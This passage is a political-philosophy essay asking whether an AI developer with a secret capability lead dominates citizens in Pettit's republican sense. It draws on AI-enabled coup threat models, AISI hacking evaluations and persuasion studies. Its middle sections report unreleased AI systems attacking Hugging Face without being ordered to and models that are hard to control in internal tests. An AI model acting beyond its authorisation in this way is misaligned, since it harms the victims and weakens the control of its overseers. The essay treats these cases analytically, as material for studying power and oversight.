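Many other companies keep secrets and can make people's lives worse. Paul Sagar notes that OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries, could sharply raise the price of oil, but he thinks it implausible that this makes everyone in the world unfree. He argues that republicans must either object to modern markets or give up their theory. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* accepts that OPEC and multinational corporations such as Google can interfere with people's freedom worldwide, because neither competition nor global regulation effectively constrains them. On this view, an AI developer with a large lead would be one of many companies that dominate people.

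Someone who rejects that conclusion can still object to the firm in variant A, because the tests depend on what a company can do and who would stop it. A bank can freeze a customer's account, but if a court would make it release the money, its managers can inconvenience her for a while without having her at their mercy. This is true even if the bank keeps secret how it decides who gets a loan.

A drug company's secret formula gives it no power over people who will never need the drug. But if the company is the only maker of a medicine that keeps some patients alive, and nobody could force it to sell to them, it could demand a great deal from those patients. It would have this power even if it published the formula, as long as nobody else could make the medicine in time.

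Cloud providers, which rent computing power and storage to other organisations, come closest to the AI firm. A provider could take down a newspaper's website or cut off a hospital's access to its records. But its customers know this and can sign contracts, keep copies elsewhere and go to court. If the provider had secretly kept a way into all its customers' files, and nobody could detect or prevent its use, its managers would be in much the same position as the leaders in variant A, even without advanced AI. If the firm in variant C still needs a discovery that may never come, it has less power over citizens today than their bank does.

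## What a hidden AI lead would let a firm do

Variant A stipulates that the firm's leaders can interfere in people's choices at will. A real developer could be well ahead of everyone else and still be unable to do this. Its lead would give it power over citizens only if:

1. its systems are much better than other people's at something that can affect citizens,
2. someone inside the company can use them freely,
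3. that use would remove, replace or misrepresent citizens' options, and
4. nobody else would stop it.

The fourth condition depends on the rest of the world as well as on the firm. If banks fix the weaknesses in their software, the firm loses some of its power even though its AI systems are as good as before.

### How a lead could become power

Two reports from April 2025 argue that a developer could come to meet all four conditions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize control of a country. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and says such AI would be far more advanced than any available at the time.

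One of its main arguments is that a single company could gain exclusive access to the best AI systems. As training costs rise, fewer companies can afford to build them. The first company to automate its own AI research might pull far ahead of the others. It could then protect its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging them.

Access might also narrow inside the leading company. In 2025, many employees could use models with few safety restrictions. As models become more dangerous, a company has good reasons to limit who can use them, but its chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability. With automation, fewer human researchers would need to know what the best systems could do. Forethought concludes that a small group might have much more powerful AI than anyone else realises.

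Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and Forethought describes people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power. A firm's engineers might refuse to carry out a harmful order, but leaders whose AI systems did the work and obeyed every order would not face that check.

The argument shows how a coup could happen, but it is much harder to say how likely one is. The firm could dominate citizens in Pettit's sense without being capable of a coup. Its leaders wouldn't have to defeat an army to lock a journalist out of her bank account, for example. But if they can't overpower the state, they would have to avoid the police, so they have power over her only if they can act without being traced.

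Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at commercial incentives. A company's most valuable use for an advanced system may be to automate its own research. This would help it build better systems and get further ahead, so it would have a reason to keep its best systems from customers and competitors, and it might never release some of them. The firm in variant C could therefore become the firm in variant A by trying to win a commercial race, even if nobody there wanted power over citizens.

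Neither report claims that a company has already done this. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use their systems internally. They think companies might apply weaker safeguards to internal systems, but say there is no public evidence either way.

### Breaking into computer systems

The strongest evidence about the first condition concerns hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

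AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures how long a task models can complete without help. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models.

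Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than this trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours, and did so on every attempt, so AISI had trouble measuring how good it was. The test was also narrow, since the tasks were self-contained and covered only some of the skills a real attack needs.

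AISI's more realistic test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to take control of the research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) says AISI didn't deliberately leave a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

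GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a company could buy a thousand such runs for about $168,000.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling these results "a floor, not a ceiling". But the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one in several respects. It had no human defenders and lacked some standard protections, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He thought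 it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent, but neither solved any in the most difficult category. Someone with the best released model could therefore break into many systems but still fail against the best-protected ones.

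AISI tested the models without the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks. A company can run its own models without those safeguards, so the results are a better guide to what its insiders could do than to what its customers could do.

Breaking into a network interferes with people only once the intruder changes what they can do. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions left some online services down for days, so anyone who needed them lost an option, at least temporarily. The report does not suggest an AI developer was responsible, but it shows how an attack on one organisation can affect people who have never dealt with the attacker.

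Unreleased models have also attacked a real company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, says they hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own systems had probably carried it out.

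The incident is good evidence that unreleased systems can break into a real organisation, but much weaker evidence that a company could use them in secret, because the victim announced the attack within days. It also casts doubt on the second condition, because OpenAI had not ordered the attack, and leaders can't interfere at will with a system that doesn't reliably do what they want.

### Changing people's minds

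The firm in variant A could also give people false information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested how persuasive AI is in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.

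The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, could spend about eight paid hours preparing, and earned more if they did well. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated to politics did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

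AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. When the experimenters limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits, compared with about 37 without them.

Pettit's definition of interference includes misrepresenting someone's options but not persuading her with accurate information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones and that participants could rarely tell them apart. A firm might therefore lose little persuasive power by making false claims.

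This still falls well short of power over what a particular person thinks. Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also signed up for a study and agreed to long conversations. A firm with this ability might tip a close election, but it couldn't count on changing any particular voter's mind.

The results also don't show that a secret lead would help much. The experiments used models such as ChatGPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, which many people could already use. If AI is persuasive because it can write a lot very quickly, a more intelligent system might not be much more persuasive.

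A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people could influence them without any AI lead. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a company could decide which positions its models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to those models. The firm in variant A has less reach because it runs its systems only internally. To mislead people, it would have to contact them through other companies' services, some of which check who their users are.

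### What six months is worth

Developers' leads are often described in months, which we can convert into a difference in the length of task their systems can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures this length for software tasks. AISI estimates from METR's data that it doubles about every 4.2 months for the best models, or every four months if Mythos Preview is included.

Suppose the length of tasks that AI systems can reliably complete doubles every four months, and one developer is six months ahead of another. Six months is one and a half doublings, so the leader's systems can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^1.5). If the competitor's best system can reliably complete tasks that take an expert one hour, the leader's can complete tasks that take about two hours and 50 minutes.

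The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. The last column of this table uses eight months, AISI's November 2025 estimate for hacking tasks.

| Lead | Ratio of task lengths if they double every 4 months | Ratio if they double every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 8 | 2.8 |
| 24 months | 64 | 8 |

The calculation assumes that both developers improve at the same steady rate. AISI calls its growth curve an imperfect model and says it is not a prediction. If the leader's systems sped up its research, as Stix and colleagues expect, a six-month lead would grow.

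Even if the numbers are right, they measure only the first of the four conditions. A system might complete much longer programming tasks without being able to harm anyone, and a small difference in task length can matter a great deal if it is just enough to defeat someone's defences. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks apart. By the same calculation, Astra should have managed tasks only about one and a half times as long, yet Sol failed Zero Energy every time and Astra solved it in every completed run.

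If a bank's defences would stop Sol but not Astra, those ten weeks would give a developer power over the bank's customers. If the defences would stop both models or neither, having the better model would not affect whether the developer could break in.

### How long a lead lasts

A visible lead in AI can disappear quickly. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had judged GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security weaknesses, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. AISI had not yet published results for other companies' models on Zero Energy, so OpenAI's later success on that test doesn't show that it has overtaken Anthropic.

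Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. AISI found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's to become available in 2027.

A shorter lead doesn't always mean a smaller difference in ability. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months, the AI of a developer eight months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leader's. The same is true of a developer four months behind if the length doubles every four months.

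These comparisons also measure the lag of open models from the date a company released its model. Suppose a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and open models catch up five months after the release. The open models would then be 11 months behind the company's internal models. If task length doubled every four months, the company could have completed tasks nearly seven times as long as open models could before the release.

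Competitors may protect citizens by catching up, but this depends on what people do with the new models. A bank with an equally good system could find and repair the weaknesses that the leading firm would exploit. If the bank did nothing, its customers would still be exposed to the firm and to anyone else who could run the open model. A lead of a few months might give the firm enough time to break into the bank, even if it is too short to build the secret army that Forethought worries about.

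### Models that companies have announced but withheld

Variant B, in which the firm has announced its systems but withholds them, has several partial counterparts in 2026.

| System | When the public learned of it | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | By April, when AISI published test results | Anthropic, testers including AISI, and a group of partner companies and organisations that used it for defensive security work; it was not generally available on 30 April |
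| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | By June, when OpenAI began a restricted preview | OpenAI and, at first, about 20 partners approved by the US government |
| GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities | August, before the model's release | OpenAI, with AISI later testing the model without safeguards |
| OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model | By October, when OpenAI published hundreds of results | OpenAI; the model itself remained unreleased |

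These cases resemble variant B because people knew about the systems and most could not use them. They don't show that the companies could interfere in anyone's choices at will. That would also depend on what the companies could do to people with the systems and whether anyone would stop them.

OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find serious, previously unknown weaknesses in many well-protected real systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. In a statement quoted by OODA Loop, OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached that level. The public could eventually use Astra for other work, but OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in a test of attempts to get round its hacking safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6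 Sol.

The mathematics model could also threaten people, even though proving a theorem doesn't itself remove anyone's options, because much of the encryption that protects online banking relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that the US National Security Agency warned in early December of a "significant threat" to the systems that protect important information, citing discoveries by leading AI companies and possible advances in quantum computing. A company that found a way to break such encryption would keep its advantage for longer if it told nobody, because banks would have no reason to change their systems.

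Nobody can publish good evidence of a secret lead without ending the secrecy. The closest thing to public evidence comes from Mills, who reports that, according to more than two dozen unnamed sources, OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than anything either company has released. If the sources are right, outsiders know that these models exist but not how large the gap is. The sources compare each company's secret models with its own public ones, so their claims aren't evidence that either company is well ahead of the other.

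Outsiders may also have to rely on rumours. *Getting Access*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, claims that a group of physicists has unpublished proofs from OpenAI and is keeping them for its own use. Nobody has confirmed this. Even if it is true, reading the proofs first would give the physicists an advantage in their field but wouldn't by itself give them power over the public.

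The lack of evidence for a large secret lead is only weak evidence that none exists, since a well-kept secret would leave little trace. Still, two dozen people talked to a journalist about unreleased models, which suggests that a company would struggle to hide a large lead that many employees knew about.

### Whose power it would be

Suppose a company has systems that could interfere with citizens. Under the Can Do test, the power belongs to whoever could cause that interference just by deciding to.

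If the board has to approve the use of the AI systems and the engineers have to carry it out, the power belongs to the company as an organised group. If the chief executive can use the systems alone and unmonitored, the power belongs to the chief executive, even if the company's rules require the board's agreement. An engineer with unmonitored access could have the same power without the leaders knowing. A company that keeps its systems secret from the world could also keep them secret from most of its staff and directors.

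Chief executives don't seem to have had this kind of sole control over their companies in 2026. Mills describes employees who fear that executives will put profit before safety, and debates within both companies about whether to train new models at all. Employees who object can refuse to work on a project or tell outsiders about it. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, four outside organisations have also had agreements since November to assess some of OpenAI's work. Leaders would depend less on their staff if AI systems took over more of the work.

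Governments can also share control over who uses a model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reports that the US government approved the first partners under an executive order. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". This gave officials influence over which outsiders could use the model, but it did not in itself limit what OpenAI's own staff could do with it. The firm in variant A has no customers for a government to approve.

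Nobody might have the power, either. Mills's sources say that some unreleased models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. If the leaders can't predict whether a system will follow their orders, they can't use it to interfere at will, although it may still harm people. Pettit would then have difficulty saying that anyone dominates citizens, unless the system is an agent with a will of its own.

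## Whether people can be dominated and wronged by a power they do not know about

Nobody outside the firm in variant A knows what its leaders could do to them. A critic of the republican argument can use this fact to deny that people are under a power they have never heard of or, if she accepts that the leaders dominate citizens, to deny that the leaders have wronged them.

In the earlier example, a landlord keeps a key to a tenant's flat without telling her. He never uses it, and she lives there happily for three years.

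### Finding out afterwards

Suppose the tenant moves out and a neighbour then tells her about the key. Pettit thinks that people who learn only later that someone had power over their basic liberties will recognise that they were badly placed at the time and did not fully enjoy freedom as non-domination. The tenant would say that she had been wrong to think she was free during the last three years, not that she became unfree when the neighbour told her.

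Pettit also argues that good laws keep people from dominating one another even if nobody notices the effect, just as antibodies can make people immune to a disease without their knowing it. If a law the tenant had never read could have protected her, it would be odd to say that the lack of such a law could affect her only if she knew about it.

Republicans think domination can make people unfree without their knowing it, and liberals accept the same about interference. Someone asleep in a locked room is not free to leave, whether or not she wakes up and tries the door.

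A liberal could still say that the tenant is upset because the landlord might have walked in. To test this, suppose the neighbour adds that the landlord is too scrupulous ever to have used the key. If the tenant then feels she has nothing to complain about, she was worried about the risk. Pettit would say that she still has a complaint about the power itself. Readers will probably disagree about this version, but they would disagree in the same way if she had known about the key all along. The example shows that ignorance doesn't cancel domination, but not that an unused power is domination in the first place.

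Skinner agrees with Pettit about secret surveillance. After Edward Snowden's revelations about American and British intelligence agencies, the website Open Democracy added a question on the subject to Richard Marshall's earlier interview with Skinner. Skinner replied that someone who reads his emails without his knowledge violates his liberty as well as his privacy, and that the mere power to read them also violates his liberty. He also says that to be free we must have no fear that there *could* be interference. Taken literally, this would make people free if they had never heard of the surveillance, but his email example shows that he cares whether the power exists.

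The agencies were already collecting people's messages, while the firm's leaders have done nothing to anyone. Skinner doesn't think this difference is decisive. In a later interview with Filip Biały, *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian*, he discusses social media companies that hold information about people for undisclosed purposes. The companies promise never to use it against people's interests. Skinner thinks the promise doesn't address the problem, because the companies still have what he calls a silent power to use the information however they choose.

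### Why people usually know who dominates them

Pettit expected hidden domination to be unusual. He argued in a 1996 paper, translated into Portuguese as *Liberdade como antipoder* (2010), that domination is usually common knowledge, meaning that everyone involved believes it exists, believes that the others believe it, and so on. People have a pressing interest in knowing whose power they are under, and the things that give one person power over another, such as physical strength, money or political office, are usually easy to see. Pettit made one exception, for people who can manipulate others from behind the scenes.

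This exception covers the firm's ability to feed people false information but not its ability to lock them out of their accounts, though that ability is also hard to see. Pettit listed technical advantage among the things that give people power, and apparently expected others to notice it. But a data center looks much the same from outside however capable its AI systems are.

Pettit thought that domination usually involves common knowledge of the power, but he did not make this part of his definition. It was still a large part of his explanation of why domination is so bad. When both sides know about the power, the weaker person can't look the stronger one in the eye, and the inequality affects how they speak to each other. In variant A, the inequality is real but does not affect how people behave toward each other.

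### A firm that underrates its own system

Pettit does require the person who dominates to know about the power. Suppose a landlord buys a building and finds a drawer of old keys that he assumes are useless. One of them opens the tenant's door. Pettit would call this a merely material power, because the landlord doesn't know that he can let himself in.

In 1996 Pettit made a similar point, that a capacity to interfere must be ready for use. He illustrated it with an old joke in which someone who is asked whether he can play the piano replies, "I don't know, I've never tried." If an agent could interfere only after recognising a potential victim, or a way of reaching one, Pettit called the agent's capacity merely virtual.

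Suppose that in January the firm's engineers test a new system carelessly and conclude that it is poor at hacking, when it could break into most banks. In March they repeat the tests properly and tell the firm's leaders what the system can do. On Pettit's view, the leaders begin to dominate the banks' customers in March, although the system hasn't changed since January. Mistakes like this are plausible, since even AISI underestimated how well 2026 models would do on its hardest hacking test.

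Citizens can be dominated by a power they don't know about, but the leaders who hold it must know. Domination means that somebody else's will decides whether you keep your options, and the leaders can't decide whether to use an ability they don't know they have. What citizens know makes no difference to that decision. Carter and Kramer don't need this rule, because the leaders' ignorance affects their measure only by making deliberate misuse less likely and perhaps an accident more likely.

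Pettit's condition is harder to apply when the leaders are unsure what their system can do. OpenAI was in this position in August 2026, when it could not yet rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. Suppose the leaders in our example think there is a one in three chance that their system could break into a particular bank. They don't know that they can interfere with the bank's customers, but they can easily find out by trying.

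The piano joke is misleading here. Someone who has never had a lesson can't play a sonata this evening, however much she wants to, but an executive could type an instruction and wait. If the system can work out the method, he needs to know very little in advance. His position is closer to that of the firm whose engineers could write the missing program in a week, and the same reasoning suggests that he already has the power, or very nearly.

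The condition could also reward a firm for not testing its systems, since leaders who never learn what a system can do will not dominate anyone with it. Kolodny objects that material powers are likely to come to light. Pettit agrees, but says this means only that domination is likely to follow. In the meantime, citizens are exposed to thieves, and to any engineer who discovers what the system can do and keeps quiet, who would himself dominate them. We can blame the leaders for this exposure without saying that they dominate anyone. If they avoid a test because they suspect what it will show, they can hardly claim ignorance.

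### When nobody flatters

Many of the republicans' most persuasive examples involve servile behaviour. Mary Wollstonecraft deplored the cunning that wives learned because they depended on their husbands, and Algernon Sydney thought that slavery naturally led to flattery. On Skinner's explanation, which follows Tacitus, a slave soon recognises that he lives at someone else's mercy and then does whatever he can to stay out of trouble. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The new (invisible) faces of power*, a newspaper column on Pettit's ideas, also attributes the slave's behaviour to his knowledge of the master's power. But citizens in variant A have no such knowledge, so the complaint about servility does not seem to apply to them.

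Pettit can reply that the eyeball test depends on whether people have good reason for fear or deference, whatever they feel. People can have such a reason without knowing it. For example, if snow covers thin ice on a lake, a woman walking across it has good reason to turn back, even though she sees only snow. Citizens in variant A likewise have a reason for caution, and would probably act on it if they learned about the firm.

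Citizens have a hidden reason for deference as well as for fear, because if they knew everything about the firm, it would make sense for them to stay on good terms with its leaders. The critic might answer that a hidden reason for fear shows only that people are in danger, since ice can give them such a reason without dominating anybody. But ice never gives people a reason for deference, and this is a real difference between depending on another person's will and being exposed to a natural danger.

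The reply still leaves the republican with a weaker complaint than Wollstonecraft had. Citizens in variant A are spared the humiliation and constant caution that make domination so miserable. In his reply to Open Democracy, printed with Marshall's interview, Skinner said that surveillance becomes much worse once people know about it, because they may censor themselves without knowing whether anything would have happened to them. He thinks liberals should also count this as a loss of freedom. By the same reasoning, daily life might be worse in variant B, where everyone knows about the firm, than in variant A.

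But fear also helps people protect themselves. A tenant who knows about the key can change the lock, and a clerk who knows her boss is in a bad mood can wait until tomorrow to ask for a day off. Citizens in variant A can't take even these small precautions.

### Three ways the leaders might wrong citizens

If republicans are right, being dominated by the leaders is bad for citizens, but it doesn't follow that the leaders have done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that theorists more often assume domination is unjust than explain why, probably because their main examples, such as slavery, are so clearly unjust. The firm's case is less clear, so it needs that explanation.

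People can be wronged without knowing it, so citizens' ignorance of the lead doesn't settle the matter in the firm's favour. A trustee who secretly spends a child's inheritance, for example, wrongs her long before she learns that there was any money. But this example doesn't show that an unused lead wrongs citizens, because the trustee has taken something from the child, while the firm's leaders haven't taken anything from anyone.

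The leaders' ability to interfere is also not enough to make their power wrong. In his 1996 paper, Pettit imagines someone who occupies the only available telephone box to prevent another person from making a call. He counts this as interference even if the occupier has every right to use the box. If interference isn't always wrong, being able to interfere can't always be wrong either.

The leaders might instead wrong citizens by holding unchecked power, by seeking it, or by keeping others from checking it. We can separate these possibilities by imagining a firm that gets its lead by accident. Its engineers are training a system to design batteries, and an unexpected improvement in their method also makes the system far better at hacking than any other. The leaders learn this from a test report.

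By Monday afternoon the battery firm's leaders dominate citizens. Pettit says that whether a power dominates doesn't depend on how it arose, even if the weaker person agreed to it. But it is hard to say what the leaders have done wrong by then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who rejects patriarchy and tries to undermine it, but whose society still gives him unjust power over women. He can dominate without wanting to, and he can't end the arrangement by himself. So merely holding such a power doesn't seem enough to wrong anyone. The leaders have more choice than he does, because they can delete the system or let someone else control its use, and the accident excuses them less the longer they do neither.

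They also didn't seek power over anyone. If other leaders had built the same system to ruin their critics, they would have done wrong even if the project had failed and they had never dominated anybody. Most real developers probably fall between these two cases. They want to beat their competitors and foresee that their systems may become dangerous. Pursuing a goal while foreseeing that it may bring dangerous power can't be wrong in itself, or it would be wrong to train as a surgeon, since surgeons cut open unconscious people. We accept surgeons' power partly because they seek it along with the licences and courts that constrain it. Pursuing a dangerous power while knowing that nothing will constrain it is much harder to defend.

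On Tuesday, the leaders of the battery firm have to decide whom to tell. If they go to an authority that can restrain them, they will have held unchecked power for a day through no fault of their own. But if they lock the report in a safe and order the engineers never to mention it, they choose to make everyone else's security depend on their own will. The accident that gave them the power doesn't excuse this choice, because they know what they are doing and could do otherwise. For the same reason, keeping the power out of reach of checks is the most convincing of the three wrongs.

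A distinction Pettit made in 1996 supports this conclusion. If a powerful man is saintly only in that he is not inclined to hurt anyone, his goodness doesn't reduce his power over others. But if he accepts that they may challenge him for breaking a code of honour, he can no longer interfere with complete impunity, and his power is a little less intense. The leaders may sincerely hold themselves to a high standard, but by hiding the report they make it impossible for anyone to accuse them of falling short of it.

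The firm's leaders might have good reasons for secrecy. An announcement could show criminals what is possible, and the government might want the system for itself. These are reasons to tell only a few people, or to spend a few weeks choosing them, but they don't justify telling nobody for as long as the leaders think best. Someone who believes that imposing a risk can be wrong may reach the same conclusion without appealing to domination, because the leaders know about the danger and could easily reduce it.

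### Whether to blame the state

Pettit would look first to the state, as he does when inadequate family law gives a husband power over his wife. There may be no offender to blame, and Pettit warns against turning complaints into indictments, because politics should focus more on understanding and rebuilding institutions than on censuring wrongdoers. This seems right about the battery firm on Monday. Citizens could ask why the law lets a chance discovery give a few executives so much power and doesn't specify what they must do next.

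The state might answer that it couldn't have known about this particular firm, but it would be less convincing to say it couldn't have known such firms might exist. A government can require every restaurant to admit health inspectors without knowing which ones have rats. By the end of 2026, AI developers had publicly announced systems with strong hacking abilities and withheld them from general release. A government that still had no reporting rules, such as a version of Mill's poison register, would have had fair warning.

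Skinner also thinks the state has a duty to legislate so that people don't have to live at others' mercy. He told Biały that states can do little about this as long as they believe that only overt interference takes away freedom.

A complaint against the state still doesn't cancel the complaint against the firm. Pettit's examples of injustice without an offender include people whose skills lose value because of a new technology, a loss that nobody need have intended. But the leaders of the battery firm know on Tuesday exactly what they are keeping from everyone. If the legislature never asked developers about their systems, citizens can reasonably complain about both the state and the firm. If it did ask and the leaders lied, the leaders bear most of the blame. They also could not easily blame a gap in the law if they had lobbied to keep it open.

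### Silence and lies

In variant A, the leaders' power is unchecked partly because of secrecy. Il Sole 24 Ore makes this point about opaque institutions in general, describing opacity as both a lack of information and "a way of guarding discretion".

Republicans hold that citizens must be able to contest what powerful people do to them. *Epistemic justice as a condition of political freedom?* (2013) argues that Pettit's conditions for a proper hearing are incomplete, because someone can have every opportunity to object and still not be properly heard if other people unjustly refuse to believe her or can't make sense of what she is saying.

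Secrecy can have a similar effect. Suppose an accountant at an electricity company notices how much power the AI firm is using and guesses what it has built. She tells her member of parliament that a company could shut anyone in the country out of their bank account. She has no proof, and he takes her for a crank. He need not be prejudiced against her, and his doubt may be reasonable given the evidence he has. The firm's leaders have the evidence that would prove her right but keep it secret. Most citizens are in an even worse position, since they don't know there is anything to contest.

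This makes silence objectionable, but not necessarily interference. Pettit allowed in 1996 that failing to do something can be interference, as when a pharmacist refuses for no good reason to sell medicine that someone urgently needs. We expect pharmacists to sell medicines, so the refusal leaves the patient worse off than she should have been. If the law required developers to report dangerous systems, a firm's silence might interfere with legislators in a similar way. Without such an expectation, the leaders are more like strangers who don't volunteer what they know.

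The leaders' purpose in staying silent also matters, because Pettit thinks interference must be more or less intentional. Leaders who say nothing to protect their research are not trying to affect anyone's choice. If they say nothing to keep an AI law off the legislature's agenda, they come closer to interfering, since Pettit says agenda-setting can remove an option.

A lie is a clearer case of interference. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill to spend £50 million a year inspecting any company with very powerful AI systems. The firm's chief executive testifies that no company has such systems. One legislator votes against the bill, believing that she is saving £50 million a year and giving up nothing, when in fact she is leaving the world's most powerful hacking system uninspected. The chief executive has interfered in her choice by misrepresenting what her vote would do, so the firm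 can no longer claim that it has never interfered with anyone. It would also interfere with voters if it told them the same lie before a referendum on the bill.

Liberals can also condemn the lie, but for different reasons. Pettit says Berlin broadly shares his own wide idea of interference, so a follower of Berlin could agree that the chief executive interfered with the legislator. Carter and Kramer count only the removal of options as interference, so they could say the legislator remained free to vote either way. They can still condemn the lie because it is dishonest, or because it makes later interference with citizens more likely.

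Many statements fall between silence and an outright lie.

| What the leaders do | Do they misrepresent anyone's options? | What is the main objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing when nobody asks | No | Nobody can contest or check their power |
| Openly refuse to answer a legislator's question | No | The power remains unchecked, though the refusal may make people suspicious |
| Publish accurate tests of their released systems so that legislators will think they have nothing better | Yes | They manipulate the legislators, although every sentence is true |
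| Tell legislators that their best systems are ordinary | Yes | They deceive the legislators |

The leaders in variant A are in the first row. A real firm would find it difficult to stay there for long, because journalists, investors and officials ask questions, and each time the leaders must reveal something, openly refuse to answer, or mislead people.

### Ordinary business secrets

The firm's defenders might reply that every company keeps secrets. Businesses hide recipes, designs and merger plans, often with legal protection. If silence about a powerful AI system wrongs citizens, a car company may seem to wrong its customers whenever it works on a new car without telling them.

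But most business secrets don't conceal anything that people need to know to protect their basic liberties. If a soft-drink company published its recipe, that wouldn't help anyone resist the company. A landlord can reasonably keep secret what he paid for a building, but he should tell the tenant that he has a key to her flat. Republican theorists object to secrets that hide a power over people from everyone who could check it.

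Even when people have a right to know about a power, they don't need to know everything about it. In the reply printed with Marshall's interview, Skinner accepted that the state may need to carry out some surveillance. He wanted people to know in advance which activities it covers, why, and what penalties they might face, and he wanted the bodies responsible to answer to Parliament. None of this requires the state to publish its files. Similarly, a company can keep its missiles' guidance systems secret without hiding that it makes missiles. An AI firm could keep its training methods confidential while telling someone outside the firm what its systems can do to people.

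Even a brief description could shorten the firm's lead, because competitors who learn that a system can do something may decide to try building one themselves. The firm has a legitimate interest in avoiding that, and could ask whoever receives the description to keep it confidential. But business secrets are usually protected to stop rivals from copying a company's work, which doesn't give the firm's leaders a reason to hide their power from the people who live under it and from everyone who might protect them.

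## What would count as a check on the firm

Suppose the firm's leaders tell one outsider, in confidence, what their systems can do. This makes citizens no freer if the outsider is a lawyer who has promised to keep quiet, but it may make them much freer if she can go to a judge and have the systems switched off within the hour. Republican theorists agree that a check requires someone outside the leadership who can act against the leaders' will, but they disagree about what else it requires.

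### Control or rules

Pettit thinks the people exposed to a power must share in controlling it. Frank Lovett, his co-author on the example of the jogger in the park, required less in his earlier work. By his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, power dominates unless it is "reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures, or goals" that everyone concerned knows about.

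Suppose the warehouse has a published rule that the employer may fire people only for theft or repeated lateness, and a tribunal enforces it. The employer wrote the rule and the clerk had no say in it. On Lovett's account, the rule can still protect her, because she knows she may speak against the road as long as she turns up on time. Pettit would agree that she is safer, but he would ask who can change the rule. If the employer can rewrite it next week, she still depends on his will.

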